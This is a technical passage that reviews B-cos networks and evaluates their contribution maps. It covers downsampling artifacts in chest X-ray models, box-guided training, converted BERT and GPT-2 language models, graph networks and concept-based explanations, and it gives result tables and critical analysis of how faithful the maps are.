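Böhle and colleagues noticed a regular grid pattern in the maps of B-cos ResNets and attributed it to downsampling. These networks shrink their feature maps by calculating new features only at every second position in each direction. A filter one position wide then uses only one position in four. Filters three positions wide overlap, so some positions enter more calculations than others. This uneven use appears as a grid in the contribution map.

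The grid therefore correctly shows how the network used the pixels, but it makes fine detail hard to read. This is a form of aliasing, in which sampling a signal too coarsely creates patterns that were not in the original.

In 2025, researchers who trained B-cos networks to diagnose chest X-rays considered the standard maps unsuitable for clinical use because the artifacts were so severe. They tried two anti-aliasing filters, which remove fine variation before the network discards positions. BlurPool averages each feature with its neighbors, while ASAP removes the high spatial frequencies that the smaller feature map cannot represent. Both are linear, so the maps can remain exact. Like the new target encoding, the filters change the network and not just how its map is displayed.

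The researchers further trained ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks on two collections of X-rays, one for detecting pneumonia and the other, VinBigData, covering several abnormalities. They averaged the results over 15 training runs. In the table, AUROC measures how well the network ranks X-rays with a disease above those without it; random guessing scores 50%. The next column gives the share of positive attribution inside the boxes that mark the disease. For the last column, they kept only pixels with at least half the map's maximum value, then divided the area where these pixels and the boxes overlap by the total area they cover together.

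| X-rays | B-cos network | AUROC | Positive attribution in the boxes | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Standard | 86.7% | 24.1% | 4.7% |
| Pneumonia | BlurPool | 87.1% | 20.1% | 10.6% |
| Pneumonia | ASAP | 87.1% | 21.1% | 9.6% |
| VinBigData | Standard | 91.9% | 9.4% | 2.3% |
| VinBigData | BlurPool | 87.7% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| VinBigData | ASAP | 87.3% | 9.9% | 5.2% |

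Both filters at least doubled the overlap, though it remained low. The share of positive attribution in the boxes fell by 3 to 4 points for pneumonia and hardly changed on VinBigData. The filters therefore made the maps more continuous without concentrating the evidence on the disease. A grid of isolated bright dots covers little of any box, so filling the gaps can raise the overlap even if the evidence comes from the same region.

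Between 98% and 100% of the contributions inside the boxes were positive for all three pneumonia networks. This is weak evidence, because a map with positive values everywhere would also score 100%.

The researchers' conclusion that the filters preserve strong predictive performance holds for pneumonia by AUROC, but on VinBigData both filters lowered AUROC by more than 4 points. Mean average precision, another measure of classification, also fell there from 53.5% to about 48%, so the cleaner maps for those X-rays explain a less accurate network.

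Data augmentation changed the share of positive attribution inside the boxes more than either filter did. Randomly shifting, rescaling, blurring and otherwise altering the training images raised the standard network's share in the pneumonia boxes from 15.6% to 24.1%. Its overlap with the boxes also rose, from 0.8% to 4.7%, even though the architecture, including the downsampling that causes the grid, was the same. This 3.9-point gain in overlap was smaller than the gains from BlurPool (5.9 points) and ASAP (4.9 points).

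## Results on object boxes, text and graphs

Researchers have tested whether contribution maps still outperform other explanations beyond image mosaics, using ordinary photographs, text, graphs and concepts inside a network. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* also applies B-cos layers to image generation. The four studies below all come from research institutes in Saarbrücken, including the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where Böhle and colleagues worked. Sukrut Rao is an author of three of them, so they are not independent replications.

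### Photographs with labeled boxes

PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014 are collections of everyday photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object. A photograph often shows several classes, and the classifier has to name all of them. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, scored attribution maps on both collections with the energy-based pointing game:

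box score = (positive attribution inside the class's boxes) / (positive attribution in the whole photograph)

The localization score works as it did for the mosaics, but with a box around the object in place of a photograph. The score of an evenly spread map now depends on the size of the object. If a cat's box covers half the photograph, such a map scores 50%.

The study mainly concerned guidance, which means training a network to classify correctly and to keep its attribution inside the boxes. Rao and colleagues added a second term to the training loss, the negative of the box score, so that training directly raises the score. They compared three ResNet-50 networks, each with its own attribution method. One, an X-DNN, is a ReLU network without biases, for which integrated gradients takes a single backward pass. Its map sums exactly to the logit, so the network shows what an exact map looks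 like without alignment pressure.

The table gives the best box scores on VOC after guidance at the input. F1 measures classification by combining the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels the network finds.

| Network | Explanation | Box score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | Contribution map | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| X-DNN | Integrated gradients | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| Conventional | Input times gradient | 55.8% | 69.0% |

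Contribution maps also had the highest box scores before guidance, and guidance raised their scores the most. The other two networks lost much more accuracy in reaching their best scores.

The advantage held only at the input. When Rao and colleagues guided the features of the last convolutional layer instead, all three networks improved. According to the appendix to *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Grad-CAM then did about as well as the contribution maps on the B-cos network.

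### What a box score assumes

A box score counts all evidence outside the box as an error, even if the network used it, like the road under the car in the earlier example. One of the networks in this study had learned to use people as evidence for a bicycle, so a faithful map for "bicycle" would score lower for highlighting the rider. The score also penalizes distortions that are part of W(x), such as the grid pattern that *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces to downsampling.

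Guidance discourages the network from using context, which makes the assumption at least partly true. This usually reduced accuracy by some amount, because context was as informative in the test photographs as in training.

Guidance with boxes for only 25 photographs, 1% of the VOC training set, raised the B-cos network's box score by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. The loss built from the box score gave the best box scores, while a loss that rewards filling the whole box gave the best overlap with the boxes. A high score on the measure a network was trained to improve is therefore mostly evidence that the training worked.

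A higher box score does not establish that the network has stopped using the context. The network may now ignore the rider, or it may still use the rider to calculate the weights on the bicycle, and the contribution map would not show that use.

Rao and colleagues also ran an experiment that can distinguish these cases. In the training images of Waterbirds-100, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water. Half of the test images of each bird type reverse this pairing, so a network that relies on the background gets them wrong. The researchers used boxes for 1% of the training images to guide the network. The table shows accuracy with the loss built from the box score.

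| Network | Guided layer | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 43.4% | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| B-cos | Input | 56.1% | 40.4% | 71.2% |
| B-cos | Final | 53.1% | 41.0% | 71.1% |
| Conventional | None | 53.7% | 39.6% | 70.8% |
| Conventional | Input | 47.9% | 42.4% | 71.2% |
| Conventional | Final | 60.7% | 56.1% | 78.1% |

Guiding the B-cos network's contribution map at the input raised accuracy on images of waterbirds on land by 12.7 points, so changing the map changed what the network relied on. Guiding the conventional network's input-times-gradient map at the input lowered accuracy on the same images by 5.8 points, which suggests that this map is less closely connected to the network's behavior. These figures are averages of two to four runs, and some results varied by several points between runs.

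But the B-cos network improved by only 3.2 points on landbirds on water, and the conventional network guided at its final layer was the most accurate overall. When the task was reversed, so that the network had to recognize the background and ignore the bird, the guided B-cos network did best, with 83.6% against 78.9% for the conventional one.

### Converting language models

In *B-cos LM*, Yifan Wang and colleagues at Saarland University and the Max Planck Institute converted the pretrained language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which turn text into features for tasks such as classification. They removed all biases and the final activation functions, and replaced each linear layer with a B-cos layer that started from the same weights. They then trained each model on its task with binary cross-entropy, setting B to 1.25 or 1.5.

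A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector called an embedding. The token's score is the sum of that vector's contributions to the logit. The embedding here includes a vector for the token's position, so the scores leave nothing out, but they don't separate the contribution of the token itself from that of its position.

Wang and colleagues used the datasets AG News (topics of news reports), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) and HateXplain (toxic posts). To measure comprehensiveness, they masked the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. To measure sufficiency, they kept only those tokens and again averaged the drop. A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. They also adapted the grid pointing game to text as the sequence pointing game, which joins texts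 of different classes, such as a sports report and a technology report. A map spread evenly over two texts scores 50%.

Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the effect of removing each token, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. Like all deletion tests, comprehensiveness has the weakness that the altered input may be unfamiliar to the model, though BERT did learn to fill in masked words during pretraining.

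The table shows results for BERT. DecompX tracks each token's share of the computation through the layers, and Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding tokens in random orders. Saloss is BERT trained with an extra loss meant to make its explanations more faithful.

| Network | Explanation | Comprehensiveness: AG News | IMDB | HateXplain | Pointing game: AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
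| B-cos | Contribution map | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 | 77.6 |
| Conventional | DecompX | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Conventional | Shapley sampling | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 82.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| Conventional | Input times gradient | 15.3 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| Saloss | DecompX | 59.4 | 59.4 | 58.7 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| Saloss | Shapley sampling | 37.7 | 65.4 | 57.1 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 72.4 |

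The contribution map beat the best method on conventional BERT by 12 to 16 points on comprehensiveness, although it led Saloss on HateXplain by only one point. Its sufficiency scores were negative on all three datasets, which means the model became more confident when it received only the highest-scoring tokens.

Wang and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently more faithful than post-hoc ones, which is nearly right. Across three models, three datasets and three measures, the contribution map came first in 23 of 27 comparisons. It lost to Shapley sampling in the IMDB pointing game with BERT. The other three losses were with RoBERTa, including the AG News pointing game, where DecompX scored 90.4 against the contribution map's 86.6, and comprehensiveness on HateXplain, where Shapley sampling on Saloss scored 55.8 against 51.3.

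These comparisons again involve different networks. If a network bases its decisions on a few words, removing those words will lower its predicted probability more, whichever method finds them. B-cos models seem to rely on fewer words.

Converting BERT lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on AG News and HateXplain and by 3.06 points on IMDB. Extra pretraining after the conversion recovered much of the loss. With 20 additional epochs, accuracy on IMDB reached 92.9%, compared with 94.1% for conventional BERT.

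### What alignment adds on text

Wang and colleagues also changed one part of the B-cos BERT at a time, using HateXplain.

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Full B-cos BERT | 59.7 | 77.6 |
| No alignment pressure (B = 1) | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy loss | 49.2 | 79.2 |
| Biases and final activations kept | 52.2 | 74.3 |
| Full B-cos BERT, explained by input times gradient | 44.9 | 53.6 |
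| Conventional BERT, explained by W(x)x | 44.9 | 70.2 |

On the same network, the contribution map clearly ranked the tokens more accurately than input times gradient did. This is useful evidence about influence, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes and might have been expected to predict masking better.

Alignment pressure explains little of the success on the masking test. Going from the conventional model's linear map to a B-cos model with B = 1 raised comprehensiveness by 12.3 points, and raising B to 1.5 added another 2.5. In the pointing game, the whole gain came from raising B. Binary cross-entropy helped with masking but slightly lowered the pointing game score, whereas Gairola and colleagues found that it greatly improved localization on photographs.

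The two tests disagree even more when alignment pressure is too high. In another set of runs on HateXplain, comprehensiveness peaked at 59.6 with B = 1.5 and fell to 27.1 with B = 2.5, while the pointing game score stayed near 77. Wang and colleagues suspect that with a high B, so few tokens have scores far from zero that the ranking of the rest becomes unreliable. Accuracy also fell, from 78.1% to 73.6%. A researcher who used only the pointing game would have missed these problems, much as localization scores did not reflect the brittleness of CoDA Nets trained with a strong penalty.

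They also measured alignment directly by calculating the cosine between weights and inputs in every B-cos layer for 100 texts. A higher B generally improved alignment, but at B = 2.5 the best-aligned pairs improved further while others had very low cosines. A trained network therefore does not approach the ideal in which every unit aligns and all exact maps agree.

B-cos maps can expose shortcuts that a model learns from biased data, but high values of B also made one such shortcut worse. Of the test posts containing the word "black", 49% were labelled toxic. Conventional BERT classified 53% of these posts as toxic, while B-cos BERT classified 57% as toxic with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5.

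Phrases such as "not good" were also difficult. The score for the whole phrase usually matched its meaning, but the score for "good" alone was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, even when the sentiment was the same. The two words interact, so separate scores have to divide their joint effect between them.

### Readers and next-word prediction

Five annotators rated explanations for 50 texts from AG News and 50 from HateXplain on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated contribution maps significantly higher than three post-hoc methods on conventional BERT, both for how easy the explanations were to follow and for how well they matched the annotators' own reasoning. These ratings are evidence that the maps are plausible. The annotators were not asked to predict the model's output on a changed text, which would have tested whether they had learned anything about the model from the maps.

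Wang and colleagues also converted two models that generate text, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, with B = 1.1. They checked whether the explanation for the next word ranked the grammatically relevant word highly. In "Katherine can't help herself", the evidence for "herself" is "Katherine". Averaged over nine kinds of grammatical test, contribution maps scored 0.756 on GPT-2, against 0.739 for the best alternative, and 0.697 on Llama, against 0.620. But the maps came first in only two of the nine kinds of test on GPT-2 and four on Llama. The relevant word is also the one a linguist would choose, and a model may have used a different clue.

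### Graphs with a planted answer

A graph consists of nodes and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a graph neural network, each node has a vector, which each layer combines with the vectors of the node's neighbors. Groß and colleagues built such networks from B-cos layers. Summing the neighbors' vectors keeps the network dynamic-linear, so its output can be split into contributions from the nodes.

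Graphs allow a kind of test that is difficult with photographs, because researchers can plant the part that determines the class. Groß and colleagues used three benchmarks:

- BA-2Motif attaches one of two five-node shapes, a house or a cycle, to a random graph, and the network has to tell which.
- Di-Halo-Benzene attaches a benzene ring with two halogen atoms to a molecule. The class depends on which halogen it is and where the two atoms sit on the ring.
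- MNIST-75sp turns handwritten digits into graphs of super-pixels. The super-pixels that belong to the digit count as the correct explanation.

If the planted part has k nodes, the test compares them with the k highest-scoring nodes. The result is the number of nodes that are in both sets divided by the number that are in at least one. If four of five planted nodes are among the five highest-scoring nodes, the result is 4/6, or 0.67.

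| Benchmark | B-cos contributions | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

GNNExplainer searches for a small set of connections that preserves a conventional network's prediction. GSAT trains a network with a built-in way to select the relevant part of the graph. GSAT was slightly faster than the B-cos network. Both took about a millisecond or less per graph, while integrated gradients took more than 60 milliseconds.

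The B-cos lead is large and appears on every benchmark. But the planted part determines the class, and a network may need only some of it. Suppose a network recognizes the house by the three nodes of its roof and calls every other graph a cycle. It would classify every graph correctly, and a faithful map would highlight those three nodes. If the next two highest scores fell outside the house, the map would score 3/7, or 0.43. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure plausibility. Their experiments do not test faithfulness because they consider it settled by the exact sum.

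For molecules, the sum also seems to leave out what the features of the chemical bonds add to the output. The network adds these features to the atoms' vectors, but the map gives no scores to bonds, so the features' contribution is assigned to no node, much like that of the position vectors in B-cos image transformers. Di-Halo-Benzene is the only benchmark in the table with bond features.

The B-cos network was less accurate than the conventional one on tasks without a known explanation. F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1 (compounds active against lung cancer) and from 0.79 to 0.73 on MolHIV (compounds that inhibit HIV). GSAT did better than the B-cos network on both. On the benchmarks with planted explanations, the B-cos network was at least as accurate as the conventional one, with F1 scores of 1.00 on two of them and 0.93 on MNIST-75sp. Its good explanation scores therefore come from tasks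 that suit the architecture, and nobody has yet measured the quality of its explanations on the harder chemical tasks.

### Concepts instead of pixels

A pixel map shows where the evidence is but not what the network recognized there. *FaCT*, by Amin Parchami-Araghi and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute, addresses this by inserting a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos image classifier. The autoencoder rewrites the features at each position as a combination of a few patterns, called concepts, from a learned dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. In most of the networks, no more than 16 or 32 concepts can be active at one position.

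The later layers receive only this rewritten version, so the logit depends only on the concepts. Because these layers are dynamic-linear and the autoencoder has no biases, the logit equals the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one photograph, the color yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". Each concept's activation also splits exactly into contributions from the pixels. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points compared with the original B-cos networks.

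As well as relying on the sum, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution on 400 photographs from 50 classes and tracked the logit and the accuracy. Both fell faster with this ranking than with rankings by saliency (the gradient) or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random deletions. All three rankings covered the same concepts in the same network, so the difference must come from the rankings.

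In the earlier layers, deleting just a few concepts that were active in every photograph made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these concepts encode the average features and so act like a bias, in which case deleting them would damage every prediction without revealing what distinguishes one class from another. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed, but contributions still gave the best ranking.

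The alternatives were fairly weak. Because there were so many concepts, the researchers used only 4 rounds of sampling for the Sobol indices, compared with 32 in earlier work with fewer concepts. They did not test integrated gradients. Like the pixel-removal tests, this test uses only the order of the scores, so it does not show that a contribution predicts the size of the drop.

In a separate study, 38 volunteers found the concepts much easier to interpret than the B-cos network's own channels. In early layers, ratings were about half a point out of five higher when a concept's pixel map appeared next to the photographs. The plotted comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts chosen for low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them, so the maps may account for only part of the increase.

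### Comparing the domains

The table gives one or two typical results from each domain, with the strongest alternative that the researchers tested.

| Domain | Kind of test | Contributions | Best alternative | Same network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (VOC, guided at the input) | Localization | 71.7% | 62.3%, integrated gradients | No |
| Text (BERT, HateXplain) | Deletion | 59.7 | 58.7, DecompX on Saloss | No |
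| Text (BERT, IMDB) | Localization | 70.4 | 71.3, Shapley sampling | No |
| Graphs (BA-2Motif) | Planted ground truth | 0.84 | 0.57, GNNExplainer and GSAT | No |
| Concepts (ImageNet) | Deletion | Steepest drop | Saliency and Sobol indices | Yes |

When researchers compared explanation methods on the same network, contributions clearly beat input times gradient on B-cos BERT and both alternatives in FaCT. On VOC, they only matched Grad-CAM at the final layer. None of these comparisons included integrated gradients, which came close to the contribution map in Gairola and colleagues' mosaics.
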